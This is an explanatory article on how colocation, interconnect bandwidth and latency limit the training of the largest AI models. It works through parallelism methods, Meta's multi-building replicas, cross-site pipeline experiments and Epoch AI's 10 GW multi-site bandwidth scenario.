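# Data-centre colocation and interconnect bandwidth as limits on training the largest AI models

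## Background: how one model is trained on many thousands of chips

A large language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training sets them by having the model predict the next word in a piece of text, measuring the error, and adjusting each parameter slightly to reduce it. Developers repeat this over trillions of words.

No single chip can do that much arithmetic in a reasonable time, and according to Hardwareluxx's *MLPerf Training v6.1*, a report on industry speed tests, many models no longer fit in the memory of one chip or even one server. Developers therefore spread a single model over thousands of graphics processors (GPUs) or similar chips, and for the largest models over tens or hundreds of thousands. They have put these chips in one place because the chips must exchange data constantly. But one place can draw only so much electric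 power, which may limit how large a training run can be.

"One place" means a site, which is a single data-centre campus with one power supply, one local network and buildings at most a few kilometres apart. Colocation, as engineers use the word, means placing the chips of one run close together. The data-centre industry uses the same word for renting out space in shared buildings.

### One training step

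Training consists of repeated steps. *$100K or 100 Days* (2024), a study of what university groups can afford to train, defines a training step as one or more forward and backward passes through the model, followed by a single update of the parameters.

Lucie-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, is a convenient example because its developers published their settings in *The Lucie-7B LLM and the Lucie Training Dataset* (2025). They used 512 Nvidia H100 GPUs and text sequences of 4,096 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). Once training was under way, each step used a batch of 1,024 sequences, or about 4.2 million tokens.

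1. The software divides the batch. Lucie's 512 chips formed 32 groups of 16, and each group held one complete copy of the model, a replica, spread over its 16 chips. Each replica received 32 of the 1,024 sequences.
2. Each replica runs the forward pass. It puts its sequences through the model and produces a prediction for every next token. The gap between the predictions and the real text is the loss.
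3. Each replica runs the backward pass, which works back through the same calculation and produces the gradient. This is a list of numbers, one per parameter, that gives the direction and strength of the change each parameter needs. For Lucie the list had 7 billion entries.
4. The replicas have processed different text, so their 32 gradients differ. An operation known as all-reduce adds them up over the network and delivers the total to every replica.
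5. Every replica makes the same update to its parameters. All copies of the model agree again, and the next batch begins.

Combining the separate results so that the copies agree is synchronisation. On a small scale the arithmetic is simple. Suppose four replicas compute 3, −1, 2 and 4 as the gradient for one particular parameter. The all-reduce gives each of them the sum, 8, and dividing by four gives an average of 2. In the plainest form of training the update is then

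new value = old value − learning rate × average gradient

where the learning rate is a small number that keeps each move modest. Lucie's peaked at 0.0003, so here the parameter would fall by 0.0006. (Lucie's developers, like most, used a refinement of this rule that also takes earlier gradients into account.) The network has to do the same for all 7 billion parameters before the next step can start.

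If a batch is too large for the chips' memory, the chips run several smaller forward and backward passes and add up the gradients. They still update the weights only once, which is why the definition allows for more than one pass.

Lucie's main training phase took 753,851 steps over 3.1 trillion tokens. It used about 500,000 chip-hours, or about 41 days on 512 chips, which gives an average step time of 4.7 seconds. Steps must run one after another, because each starts from the parameters the previous one produced. Total training time is therefore step time multiplied by the number of steps. A developer who wants to finish sooner must either take fewer steps or make each one shorter.

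Adding chips shortens each training step, up to a point. In *Tucano 2 Cool* (2026), a project to train Portuguese-language models, a step over about 4 million tokens took 75.6 seconds on 16 chips and 10.1 seconds on 128. That is 7.5 times the speed from eight times the chips, which is close to ideal. In *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026), dividing a 70-billion-parameter model more finely over eight times as many chips made each step only 3.75 times faster. In the researchers' fitted performance model, dividing it further gave no more speed, because communication and other overheads offset the gain.

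The all-reduce also lets one slow server hold up the entire job, because no replica can update until the sum is complete. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) describes a cluster of 504 GPUs in 63 servers, where the eight GPUs inside a server communicate over their own fast connections and the gradients travel between servers over a separate network.

### Training compute and utilisation

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that go into a model. The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, roughly one addition or multiplication. The totals are so large that the field writes them in shorthand: 2e25 FLOP is a 2 followed by 25 zeros. The speed of a chip is a rate, in FLOP per second. For any run,

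training compute = number of chips × peak speed per chip × utilisation × time

Utilisation is the share of peak speed that the chips achieve, and it is always well below 100%. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the computing behind AI, estimates that Meta used 4e25 FLOP to train Llama 3.1 405B on 16,000 H100s over 72 days. An H100 can perform about 1e15 FLOP per second at the 16-bit precision that Meta used. At full speed, the cluster would have performed about 1e26 FLOP in 72 days, so utilisation was roughly 40%. The 72 days include any interruptions, which would lower this figure.

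Measured utilisation on running systems is somewhat higher. Engineers at ByteDance and Peking University, in *MegaScale* (2024), reached 55.2% on 12,288 GPUs with a model of 175 billion parameters, 1.34 times what they got from Megatron-LM, a widely used training program. The Tucano developers measured about 53% on 16 chips and, calculated the same way, just under 50% on 128. Some of the shortfall arises inside the chip, where arithmetic units wait for data from memory. Some comes from the network, and that part tends to grow with the number of chips. At 40% utilisation, a cluster of 100,000 chips does the work of 40,000 running at peak speed.

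### Bandwidth and latency

Two different properties of a network decide how long the chips wait. Bandwidth is the amount of data a link carries per second. Latency is the delay before data sent from one end reaches the other, however little is sent. Very roughly,

transfer time = latency + size of the data ÷ bandwidth

Network engineers measure bandwidth in bits per second, while file sizes are usually given in bytes of eight bits each. A gigabit per second (Gbps) is a billion bits per second, a terabit per second (Tbps) is a thousand gigabits per second, and a petabit per second (Pbps) is a thousand terabits per second. The servers in *From Detection to Recovery* each have eight 400 Gbps network ports, for a total of 3.2 Tbps.

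A one-gigabyte file (8 gigabits) could be sent over either of two links. One is 5,000 km of optical fibre at 400 Gbps, and the other is 1 km at 10 Gbps. Light covers about 200,000 km per second in fibre, so the latency is 25 milliseconds on the long link and 0.005 milliseconds on the short one.

| | Long, fast link (5,000 km, 400 Gbps) | Short, slow link (1 km, 10 Gbps) |
|---|---|---|
| Latency | 25 ms | 0.005 ms |
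| Total time for 1 gigabyte | 45 ms | 800 ms |
| Total time for 1 kilobyte | 25 ms | 0.006 ms |

The long link delivers the large file almost 18 times faster, but the tiny file more than 4,000 times slower. Extra bandwidth would not speed up the tiny file, because nearly all of its 25 milliseconds is travel time. An operator can add bandwidth by laying more fibre, but this does not shorten the distance between two cities.

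Training involves both kinds of traffic. A gradient with billions of entries is like the large file, while other exchanges are small and frequent. Delays matter even inside one building. *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (2026) reports that every all-reduce or similar call on the Alps supercomputer carried a fixed delay, and that the delays from many small calls added up to a real slowdown even where bandwidth was sufficient. After engineers reworked the software, 4,096 GPUs trained a 70-billion-parameter model at about 80% of the speed that perfect scaling would have given.

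### How large training runs have been

Few developers publish their training compute, so most figures are outside estimates. Epoch AI's estimates are the most widely used, but they vary a good deal in quality.

| Model | Year | Estimated training compute | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | 2023 | 2.1e25 FLOP | Hardware and duration; low precision |
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | 2024 | 3.8e25 FLOP | Parameter count and amount of data; high precision |
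| Claude Opus 4 (Anthropic) | 2025 | 1.5e26 FLOP | Inference from related models; speculative |
| Grok 3 (xAI) | 2025 | 4.6e26 FLOP | Hardware, time and company statements; high precision |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | 2025 | about 5e26 FLOP | Company statements, often vague |

For models whose developers disclose almost nothing, Epoch AI estimates training compute from test scores. When its researchers tried this on models whose compute they already knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. If the method gives 3e25 FLOP, the true figure could easily be 1.5e25 or 6e25.

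In July 2026, Epoch AI still listed Grok 4 as the largest training run with a published estimate, at about 25 times the size of GPT-4's. On the same page, Epoch AI estimates that training compute for leading language models has grown roughly fivefold a year since 2020, with a plausible range of four to six. Grok 4 used 246 million H100-hours, according to a separate Epoch AI estimate, which is equivalent to 100,000 chips running for a little over 100 days. Lee (2025) calculated in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* that the largest data centre operating in December 2025 could complete more than 20 runs of that size in a month.

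No published estimate of this kind covers the largest closed models of 2026. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, found no reliable compute figures for recent models, only a speculation by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt that Mythos took around 1e27 FLOP. Greenblatt inferred this from Anthropic's overall supply of computing power.

In December 2026 Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote on X that most of the Claude models released that year had each taken less than 1e26 FLOP to train, often far less, including some that had pushed the frontier. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports the statement, while IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* credits the figure to another co-founder, Jared Kaplan. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a thread on the forum LessWrong, Anthropic clarified that the total includes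 reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, which follows pretraining on text. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, describes this stage as teaching a model to solve science problems and write code, among other things.

The figure is surprisingly low, but Vladimir Nesov, who writes often about the scale of AI training, pointed out in the same thread that the word "most" leaves room for Mythos and Fable, Anthropic's top models, to have used more. They probably did, though nobody outside the company knows how much more. The largest run matters most for the question of power, and Anthropic's statement gives no figure for it.

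### Why gigawatts

Developers often describe their computing capacity in gigawatts of electric power. OpenAI, for instance, gives its total as 0.2 GW in 2023, 0.6 GW in 2024 and 1.9 GW in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). These totals cover all the company's uses of its chips, including answering users, so they are much larger than the power used for any single training run.

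One reason to measure a cluster by its power instead of its chip count is that chips are not interchangeable. Hardwareluxx reports that SpaceX's Colossus 2 system contains 110,000 of one Nvidia model and 440,000 of a newer one, so comparing its total of 550,000 with the number of chips in an H100 cluster would be misleading. Power is a common measure, though an imperfect one, since newer chips do more arithmetic per watt. Another reason is that a company can order more chips, but it can run only as many as the site's electricity supply can support.

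An H100 chip draws up to 700 watts, but Epoch AI estimates that the processors, network switches and cooling around it bring the total to about 1,700 watts per chip. At that rate, the 16,000 H100s used to train Llama 3.1 405B needed about 27 megawatts, and a gigawatt would power nearly 590,000.

Gigawatts measure the rate at which a site draws electricity, and gigawatt-hours measure the amount it has used. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 took 310 gigawatt-hours, assuming that chips draw about three quarters of their peak power on average during training. A one-gigawatt supply delivers that much energy in 13 days. Power alone therefore does not determine the size of a run, because a developer with a smaller supply can train for longer and release the model later.

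Training compute also grows faster than the power it requires. Soon after Llama 3.1 was released, Epoch AI's researchers projected a 2030 training run of 2e29 FLOP, 5,000 times as much compute as Llama 3.1 used. They expected more efficient chips to cut the power needed by a factor of four, lower-precision arithmetic by a factor of two, and longer runs by a factor of three. Together these cut it 24-fold, so power demand would rise only about 200-fold, to around 6 GW. Epoch AI's later report *AI in 2030* puts growth in frontier AI's power demand at about 2.1 times a year, against four to five times for training compute.

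## Colocation: which chips have to be close together

Developers have normally assumed the strictest form of colocation. *Agora* (2026), a proposal for training models over the internet, describes this as a fixed pool of identical chips on one purpose-built, high-speed network.

However, some of a training run's traffic hardly needs the chips to be close together. *The Life of a Token* (2026) distinguishes the front-end network, which brings in the training text and stores saved copies of the model, from the back-end network, which carries the traffic between the chips. At four bytes per token, a batch of 60 million tokens of text takes up only 240 megabytes. Developers put chips close together because of the back-end traffic, and its volume depends on how they divide the model among the chips.

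### From one rack to another continent

The closest chips share a rack, a cabinet of servers. In Nvidia's NVL72 racks, 72 GPUs communicate over NVLink, Nvidia's own chip-to-chip connection. Other makers build similar groups of tens to thousands of chips, such as Google's TPU pods (*Mixture-of-Kittens*, 2026). *Scaling Intelligence* (Tithi, Abuhatzera et al., 2025) gives NVLink's bandwidth as 900 gigabytes per second in each direction, or 7.2 Tbps, per GPU. The Ethernet that connects one group to the next typically carries about 50 gigabytes per second (400 Gbps), one-eighteenth as much.

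For greater distances, *CrossPipe* (Chen, Kubicek and colleagues, 2025) calculates figures for campuses from the best hardware on sale and uses measurements on rented machines for cloud regions.

| Where the other chip is | Bandwidth | Latency |
|---|---|---|
| Same rack | 7.2 Tbps per chip | about 0.5 microseconds |
| Another rack in the same hall or building | 400–800 Gbps per chip | about 2 microseconds |
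| Another building on the same campus | 800 Gbps per port | up to 10 microseconds |
| Another campus, up to 40 km away | 200 Gbps per port | 10–200 microseconds |
| Same cloud region, rented machines | about 11 Gbps | about 1 millisecond |
| Another region or continent, rented machines | 1.4–5 Gbps | 30–100 milliseconds |

The two shortest latencies are assumptions that Tithi and colleagues made for systems they expected around 2026. A complete exchange takes longer than the link delay alone. *One-Sided Expert-Parallel All-to-All for Mixture-of-Experts Inference over NVLink* (2026) reports a measured round trip of about 17 microseconds for a small exchange within one NVL72 rack, and the time was nearly the same with 64 GPUs as with 8.

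The cloud rows show what a customer gets on a shared network. A developer with its own fibre can have far more bandwidth between regions, but not much lower latency.

### Four ways to divide a model

Lucie-7B was trained using data parallelism, with 32 replicas each working on its own share of the batch. The amount of gradient data they exchange grows with the number of parameters, but not with the amount of text per step.

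Tensor parallelism splits each layer across several chips. A layer consists largely of multiplying a list of numbers by a table of parameters. Suppose the list is 1, 2, 3, 4 and one row of the table is 2, 0, 1, 5. The result for that row is 1×2 + 2×0 + 3×1 + 4×5 = 25. If one chip holds the first two parameters and another holds the last two, the first chip gets 2 and the second gets 23. The chips must add these partial results before either can go on to the next operation.

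Gherghescu, Bădoiu and colleagues (2024), in *I've Got 99 Problems But FLOPS Ain't One*, count four of these exchanges per layer in the forward pass, which together move about as much data as two all-reduces. The backward pass requires about as much communication again. Because each operation needs the result of the one before, the chips in a conventional design have nothing useful to compute while they wait for an exchange to finish.

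Gherghescu and colleagues estimated how slower links would affect training for a hypothetical model of about 100 trillion parameters. With fast connections inside each rack, the chips would spend about 5% of each training step waiting for the network. If those connections ran at 800 Gbps, the speed assumed for links between racks, the share would exceed 40%.

A related method, sequence parallelism, divides long texts among chips and also requires exchanges within the layers.

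In a mixture-of-experts model, many layers contain several alternative sub-networks, called experts, and a small routing component picks a few of them for each token. Expert parallelism places these experts on different chips. In every expert layer, each chip therefore sends tokens to many other chips, and the results are then sent back. Each of these two exchanges is called an all-to-all. DeepSeek-V3, a model with 685 billion parameters, has 58 expert layers with two all-to-alls in each.

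According to *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026), these exchanges take around 20% of DeepSeek-V3's training time when the experts are divided 64 ways within one NVL72 rack, and 40–60% when the same division is spread across separate eight-GPU servers. Both figures are from before any optimisation, and the two cases also use different chips, so the rack does not account for the whole difference. Modelling by Tithi and colleagues also supports keeping the experts close together. Once they fit inside the fast group, the traffic left for the slower network takes less than 1% of the running time.

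Pipeline parallelism divides a model's layers, in order, among groups of chips called stages. Between layers, the model represents each token as a list of numbers called activations. The length of this list is the model's width, which is 16,384 for Llama 3 405B. Each stage runs its layers and sends the activations to the next stage. In the backward pass, a list of the same length travels the other way for each token. The software splits the batch into small portions called micro-batches, so that later stages can start before the first stage has processed the whole batch. The time a stage spends idle, waiting for its next micro-batch, is called a bubble.

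Large runs combine several of these methods. *Agora* reports that Meta used tensor, pipeline, sequence and data parallelism to train Llama 3 405B, while DeepSeek left out tensor parallelism for DeepSeek-V3 and relied on pipeline parallelism and a 64-way split of the experts.

Chen and colleagues conclude that chips using tensor, sequence or expert parallelism must stay close together, because these methods require large or frequent exchanges within the model's layers. They consider only pipeline and data parallelism to be candidates for links between sites.

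### A worked example with two sites

The following example uses assumed figures, not those of an actual model, to show the gap between the methods. The example model is 16,384 numbers wide, with 100 layers and 1 trillion parameters. Each training step uses a batch of 60 million tokens, every number takes 16 bits (2 bytes), and the developer wants to divide the work between two sites.

The activations for the whole batch, at one point in the model, come to

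60 million tokens × 16,384 numbers × 2 bytes = 1.97 terabytes (TB).

In an all-reduce between two sites, each site sends as much data as one full list contains. Half is partial sums for the other site to complete, and half is finished totals.

| How the sites divide the work | Calculation | Each site sends per step |
|---|---|---|
| Tensor parallelism: half of every layer at each site | 1.97 TB × 4 all-reduces × 100 layers | about 790 TB |
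| Pipeline parallelism: layers 1–50 at one site, 51–100 at the other | 1.97 TB, one way in each pass | about 2 TB |
| Data parallelism: complete replicas at each site | 1 trillion parameters × 2 bytes | 2 TB |

Tensor parallelism needs almost 400 times as much traffic as pipeline or data parallelism. Over a 10 Tbps link, it would take more than ten minutes per step, while either of the others would take under two seconds.

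Expert parallelism across the two sites would be little better. If every layer had experts at both sites, and nearly every token needed at least one at the other site, each site would send about 1 TB per layer to deliver its tokens and another 1 TB to return results. The backward pass would repeat both transfers, bringing the total to roughly 390 TB per site over 100 layers.

The match between pipeline and data parallelism is a result of the chosen batch. Pipeline traffic grows with the number of tokens per step, and gradient traffic grows with the number of parameters. They are equal when

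tokens per batch = parameters ÷ width,

which here is about 61 million. Chen and colleagues list the same ratio for real models, and it is about 25 million for Llama 3 405B and 96 million for DeepSeek-V3. With smaller batches than that, a pipeline between two sites sends less data than a gradient exchange. Mixture-of-experts models tend to have many parameters for their width, which favours pipelines.

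But traffic of equal volume can differ in how much distance it tolerates. Two replicas exchange gradients once per step, in two rounds, so a one-way delay of 30 milliseconds adds about 60 milliseconds to each step. Even this added time can often be avoided, because the backward pass finishes the last layers' gradients first, and the network can start sending those while the chips are still working on the earlier layers.

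Pipeline traffic crosses the link once per micro-batch in each direction, and the receiving site cannot start on a micro-batch before it arrives. The most common schedule, 1F1B (one forward, one backward), saves memory by holding back new micro-batches at the first site until the gradients for earlier ones have returned. A late arrival therefore delays the next departure and, in turn, the next arrival. Chen and colleagues show that the number of delays that add up grows in proportion to the number of micro-batches. With 32 micro-batches and one 30-millisecond delay for each, the chips would lose about a second per step.

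A developer can hide these delays by letting the first site start more micro-batches before it waits, but the chips must keep each micro-batch's activations in memory until its backward pass.

### Meta's replicas in separate buildings

Meta has applied the placement rule to a cluster of about 98,000 H100 GPUs, described in *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026). The cluster is still one site, with a single network spanning several nearby buildings. Within each building, racks are grouped into zones that share a layer of switches. Compared with latency between two GPUs in the same rack, latency is 7 times higher between racks in the same zone, 15 times higher between zones and 30 times higher between buildings.

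Bandwidth is also lower between zones and between buildings, where the links are oversubscribed 1:2.8. If every GPU in a zone sent data out at full speed, the links could carry only about 36% of it.

Salpekar and colleagues therefore keep each replica inside one zone or one building. Their large test trained a model with several trillion parameters on twelve replicas in four buildings. Each replica had 8,192 GPUs and used tensor, sequence and pipeline parallelism internally, and only gradients passed between replicas. Each GPU exchanged gradients with the GPUs that held the same part of the model in the other replicas. These GPUs formed a ring, in which each sends to one neighbour and receives from another, to avoid overloading the oversubscribed links.

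The exchange also overlapped with the backward pass. In a separate small test, GPUs in different zones exchanged messages at 40 to 45 gigabytes per second. Meta's engineers designed the system for messages of 200 to 500 megabytes per GPU, which take about a hundredth of a second or less at that speed. A normal training step took about 20 seconds, so congestion with all 98,000 GPUs sending at once could make the exchange several times slower without lengthening the step much.

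The design was mainly meant to cope with failures, which are frequent with so many chips. Salpekar and colleagues expect one every 18 minutes on 100,000 GPUs. In ordinary training, all the chips must then restart together, which took about 10 minutes at this scale and leaves 8 minutes of useful work in every 18, or 44%. If the chips are grouped into twelve complete replicas, only the replica with the broken chip has to restart, and the others keep training.

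To test this, the engineers shut down one replica during training. They calculated that a failure would stop the whole cluster for 3 minutes, after which it would run with 11 of 12 replicas for 7 minutes and with all of them for 8:

(8 + 7 × 11/12) ÷ 18 = 80%.

The 80% is a projection from one short run, and it is somewhat optimistic. The cluster stopped for about 3 minutes after the shutdown and lost another 100 seconds when the replica rejoined. The engineers had traced 90 seconds of this delay to two fixable faults but had not yet repeated the test. With the measured delays, the same formula gives about 72%.

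The 44% may be too pessimistic as well. On a job with 32,000 GPUs, Meta recorded 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day. At that rate, a job on 98,000 GPUs in eight-GPU servers would be interrupted about every 50 minutes, and ordinary training would also reach about 80%. The 18-minute figure is right only if each chip fails much more often on the larger cluster.

Losing and regaining replicas changes how much text the model trains on in each step, which might harm the finished model. Salpekar and colleagues could test this only on 256 GPUs, with models of 3 billion active parameters. They found no distinguishable difference in the final results, even when three replicas failed at once.

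Twelve replicas in four buildings trained one model together, at the same speed per chip as Meta's earlier software reached when nothing failed, but the test did not cover distant sites. Gherghescu and colleagues calculated how the same layout would work across the United States, with 1.67 million GPUs divided between the east and west coasts. Each coast would hold 348 complete replicas. Tensor parallelism would stay inside racks, pipelines would run between racks on one coast, and only gradients would cross the country. They found that the backward pass would completely hide the 30-millisecond delay, provided the links had enough bandwidth and lost no data.

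### Pipelines stretched across sites

Some researchers have nevertheless split pipelines between sites, partly because a pipeline can send less data than a gradient exchange, and partly because a developer may have too few chips in one place to hold a full replica. *Bandwidth-Aware and Cost-Efficient Pipeline Parallel Scheduling in Geo-Distributed LLM Training* (2026) reports that, over slow links, training can take up to 24 times as long as a run inside one cluster.

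Chen and colleagues tried to avoid the accumulating delays with software that reorders the work according to the speed of the link. They ran it on at most 64 GPUs of the Swiss supercomputer Alps, all in one place, and added delays to imitate two sites. The larger of their two test models had layers the size of those in Llama 3 70B.

Their schedules cut the time per step by up to 33.6% compared with standard schedules that used the same amount of memory. Against standard schedules with better-timed communication, the gain was up to 21.9%.

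Extra memory helped much more with latency than with low bandwidth. With double the memory for activations and double the batch, a simulated one-way delay of 76 milliseconds (equal to about 15,000 km of fibre) made each micro-batch about 6% slower than with no delay. When the link was also slow enough that each transfer took another 76 milliseconds, the slowdown rose to 34%. Dividing the same model among four simulated sites made it another 23% slower.

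Chen and colleagues simulated training a model closer to frontier size, Llama 3 405B, with the chips split equally between two sites. They compared pipeline parallelism and data parallelism across the link between the sites. At 32 Gbps, the pipeline was up to about three times faster than data parallelism, but this advantage disappeared above about 8 Tbps. At 512 Gbps, the pipeline took 1.3 times as long as training at a single site. Latencies of 4 to 128 milliseconds made little difference, because each stage already needed 109 milliseconds of computing per micro-batch.

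This comparison is biased against data parallelism because the simulation assumed that chips sit idle while gradients cross the link, whereas Meta's system computes during the exchange. The assumption matters little at 32 Gbps, where the transfer would take far longer than the computing. At higher bandwidths, where much of the exchange could overlap with the backward pass, the assumption makes pipelines look better than they are.

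In *GeoPipe*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained versions of Llama 2 with 13 and 72 billion parameters on 64 of Huawei's Ascend chips. The chips were in three data-centre regions, connected by a real optical network with 120 km of fibre and 3.2 Tbps of total capacity. They kept tensor parallelism inside each eight-chip server, and only pipeline traffic left the region. Like Chen and colleagues, they hid the delay by letting pipeline stages start more micro-batches in advance.

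They report that this cut the share of idle time by up to 78.91%, but steps became only about 9.1% faster. If both figures come from the same run, the chips were idle for about 11% of each step before the change and 2% or 3% after it. The test also involved little latency, since light covers 120 km of fibre in 0.6 milliseconds.

Both experiments were far smaller than the largest runs, using at most 64 chips, against 8,192 in just one of Meta's replicas. Some of the conditions would also be hard to reproduce at a larger scale. A capacity of 3.2 Tbps for 64 chips is 50 Gbps per chip, which would come to 5 Pbps for 100,000 chips. A very large model would probably need less bandwidth per chip, because a model's parameter count usually grows faster than its width, so the chips do more arithmetic for each number they send.

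Distance also slows training more when a model is divided into more stages. Chen and colleagues point out that each stage then does less work, so a fixed delay takes up a larger share of the time. Salpekar and colleagues warn that, in fault-tolerant systems that rebuild broken pipelines, long delays and limited bandwidth between data centres may make the pipelines less efficient.

Splitting a pipeline across two sites also means that every replica spanning them stops if the link fails, whereas a site with complete replicas could in principle continue alone, as Meta's healthy replicas did. Pipelines are therefore most attractive where bandwidth between sites is scarce, or where neither site can hold a full replica. Developers of the largest models can usually fit at least one replica at each site, so the better option for them is to exchange gradients, or to exchange updates less often, as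 in DiLoCo.

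## Bandwidth: how much data must pass between sites in each step

When sites hold complete replicas and exchange only gradients, the bandwidth a developer needs depends on the size of the gradient and the time available to send it:

bandwidth = parameters × bits per parameter ÷ time allowed for synchronisation

The time allowed for synchronisation depends on how much delay the developer accepts. The trillion-parameter model in the two-site example has a gradient of 2 terabytes, or 16 terabits. With 20-second steps and a 5% delay, the sites have one second for the exchange and need a 16 Tbps link. With 5-second steps, they have a quarter of a second and need 64 Tbps. The time allowed must also cover the signal's travel through the fibre, which takes up a larger share of that time as steps get shorter.

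For a mixture-of-experts model, the formula uses the total number of parameters. Each token passes through only a few experts, but a batch of many millions of tokens reaches practically all of them, so the gradients for nearly all parameters must be sent. Training such a model therefore requires sending far more data per arithmetic operation than training a dense model, in which every token uses every parameter.

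### How the sites add up their gradients

The simplest way to add up gradients from many sites would be to send them all to one central site, which returns the total. With 23 sites, the central one would have to receive 22 full gradients and send out 22 more in every step. Ring all-reduce spreads this load evenly. The sites form a ring and cut the gradient into as many parts as there are sites. Here is an example with three sites and a gradient of only three numbers:

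| | Part 1 | Part 2 | Part 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site A | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Site B | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Site C | 7 | 8 | 9 |

1. A sends part 1 to B, B sends part 2 to C, and C sends part 3 to A. Each receiver adds its own number. B now has 5 for part 1, C has 13 for part 2, and A has 12 for part 3.
2. Each site passes on the sum it has just made. C completes part 1 (5 + 7 = 12), A completes part 2 (13 + 2 = 15), and B completes part 3 (12 + 6 = 18).
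3. The finished totals travel round the ring in the same direction for two more rounds, until every site has 12, 15 and 18.

Each site has sent four numbers, although the gradient has only three. With M sites, each link carries 2 × (M − 1) ÷ M times the gradient's size, which is 1 for two sites, 1.33 for three and 1.91 for 23. This multiple stays below 2 for any number of sites.

Long-distance fibre links normally carry data in both directions, so a two-way ring uses capacity that a one-way ring leaves idle. In the example, A and C send their numbers for part 1 to B at the same time, and B adds them to its own and returns the total to both. A and C total the other parts in the same way. The exchange takes two rounds instead of four, and each link carries two numbers in each direction instead of four in one direction. With many sites, each direction of each link carries about one full gradient,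 half as much as in the one-way ring.

A small site in the ring needs links as fast as a large site's, because every link carries the full gradient. Adding a site barely increases traffic on the existing links, but it requires another link of the same capacity.

### Critical batch size

Step time is the batch size divided by the number of tokens the whole cluster processes per second. Bigger batches therefore mean longer steps, fewer synchronisations and a lower bandwidth requirement. They help only up to a point, because each batch is used to estimate the gradient, and once that estimate is precise enough, adding more text to the step achieves little.

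The critical batch size marks the point where this happens. Bergsma, Dey and colleagues (2025), in *Power Lines*, use a definition that dates from 2018. Suppose that a model needs at least a certain number of tokens to reach a target loss, and that it gets by with this minimum when batches are small. With larger batches it needs

tokens = minimum tokens × (1 + batch size ÷ critical batch size).

Training also requires a minimum number of steps, however large the batch. At the critical batch size, it takes twice the minimum number of both tokens and steps.

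| Batch size, relative to critical | Tokens, relative to minimum | Steps, relative to minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 11 |
| 0.25 | 1.25 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 3 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 5 | 1.25 |

Increasing the batch from half the critical batch size to the critical batch size cuts the number of steps by a third but uses a third more tokens. Doubling the batch again cuts the number of steps by a quarter but uses 50% more tokens.

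To measure the critical batch size, Bergsma and colleagues trained small models with many combinations of batch size and amount of data. For each batch size, they fitted a curve of loss against data to find how many tokens were needed to reach a given loss. They then fitted the formula above to these token counts. They found that the critical batch size grows roughly as the square root of the amount of training data and does not depend on model size.

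Training on chips that are far apart favours using a smaller model and more data, because the smaller model has a smaller gradient and the extra data allows larger batches.

### Epoch AI's 10 GW scenario

Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* (2025) calculates the bandwidth needed for a training run 100 times the size of Grok 4's. In its scenario, 4,800 km of dedicated fibre connects data centres next to 23 gas power plants in the eastern United States, each with roughly 300 to 800 megawatts of spare capacity. Each site processes a share of every batch in proportion to its computing power. The researchers used these plants to show that the power exists, and did not expect them to be available.

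1. Ten gigawatts would run about 51,000 of Nvidia's NVL72 racks, or 3.7 million GPUs, with a combined peak speed of about 2e22 FLOP per second at 8-bit precision. At 30% utilisation, they would perform about 5e28 FLOP in 100 days.
2. That is enough to train a mixture-of-experts model with 72 trillion parameters, of which each token uses 4 trillion, on 2,000 trillion tokens. The usual estimate is 6 FLOP per active parameter per token, and 6 × 4 trillion × 2,000 trillion = 4.8e28.
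3. The researchers extrapolated Bergsma and colleagues' results to this amount of data and got a critical batch size of 1.1 billion tokens. DeepSeek-V3's largest batch was 63 million.
4. Dividing 2,000 trillion tokens by 1.1 billion gives about 1.8 million steps. Over 100 days, each step can last about 4.8 seconds.
5. The researchers allowed synchronisation to take 5% of the processing time, or about 250 milliseconds per step. At worst, this would add five days to the run.
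6. At 16 bits per parameter, the gradient comes to 72 trillion × 16 = 1.15 petabits.
7. With a two-way ring and links of 6 Pbps in each direction, sending the gradient takes about 190 milliseconds. The signal's travel time adds 24 milliseconds, for a total of just under 220.

Each link in the ring between sites would need 6 Pbps, thirty times the capacity of MAREA, a transatlantic cable that carries 200 Tbps. Epoch AI nevertheless estimates that the network would add less than 1% to the cost of building the data centres. The racks could also send data fast enough. Each NVL72 rack has 28.8 Tbps of external network ports, so the smallest site, with about 1,530 racks, could send 44 Pbps. Its two links would need 12 Pbps of that, leaving the rest for traffic within the site.

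The scenario assumes, as a worst case, that the entire run is pretraining. The researchers expect real runs to use much of their computing to generate synthetic text and reinforcement-learning rollouts, which is easier to spread across sites.

However, the 5% covers only the time the chips spend waiting for the network, not the extra tokens that training with a large batch requires. According to the formula for critical batch size, 2,000 trillion tokens in batches of the critical size would improve the model only about as much as 1,000 trillion tokens in small batches. The same trade-off applies to a run at a single site, but its faster network makes smaller batches easier to use.

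A developer with several sites could also buy more bandwidth and use smaller batches. If the critical batch size is 1.1 billion tokens, halving the batch cuts the tokens needed for a given loss by a quarter, from 2 to 1.5 times the minimum. It also raises the bandwidth requirement from 5.4 Pbps (which Epoch AI rounds up to 6) to about 12 Pbps. If fibre is as cheap as Epoch AI estimates, this would probably save money, because a quarter of the computing costs far more than the links. Halving the batch again would require 33 Pbps per link, and two such links would exceed the 44 Pbps that the smallest site's racks can send.

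### How reliable is the batch size?

The 1.1 billion token figure is the weakest input in the scenario. Bergsma and colleagues trained dense models with an architecture similar to GPT-2's. In one of their larger validation runs, they trained a model with 3.3 billion parameters on about 100 billion tokens. Epoch AI applied the result to a mixture-of-experts model with 20,000 times as much data.

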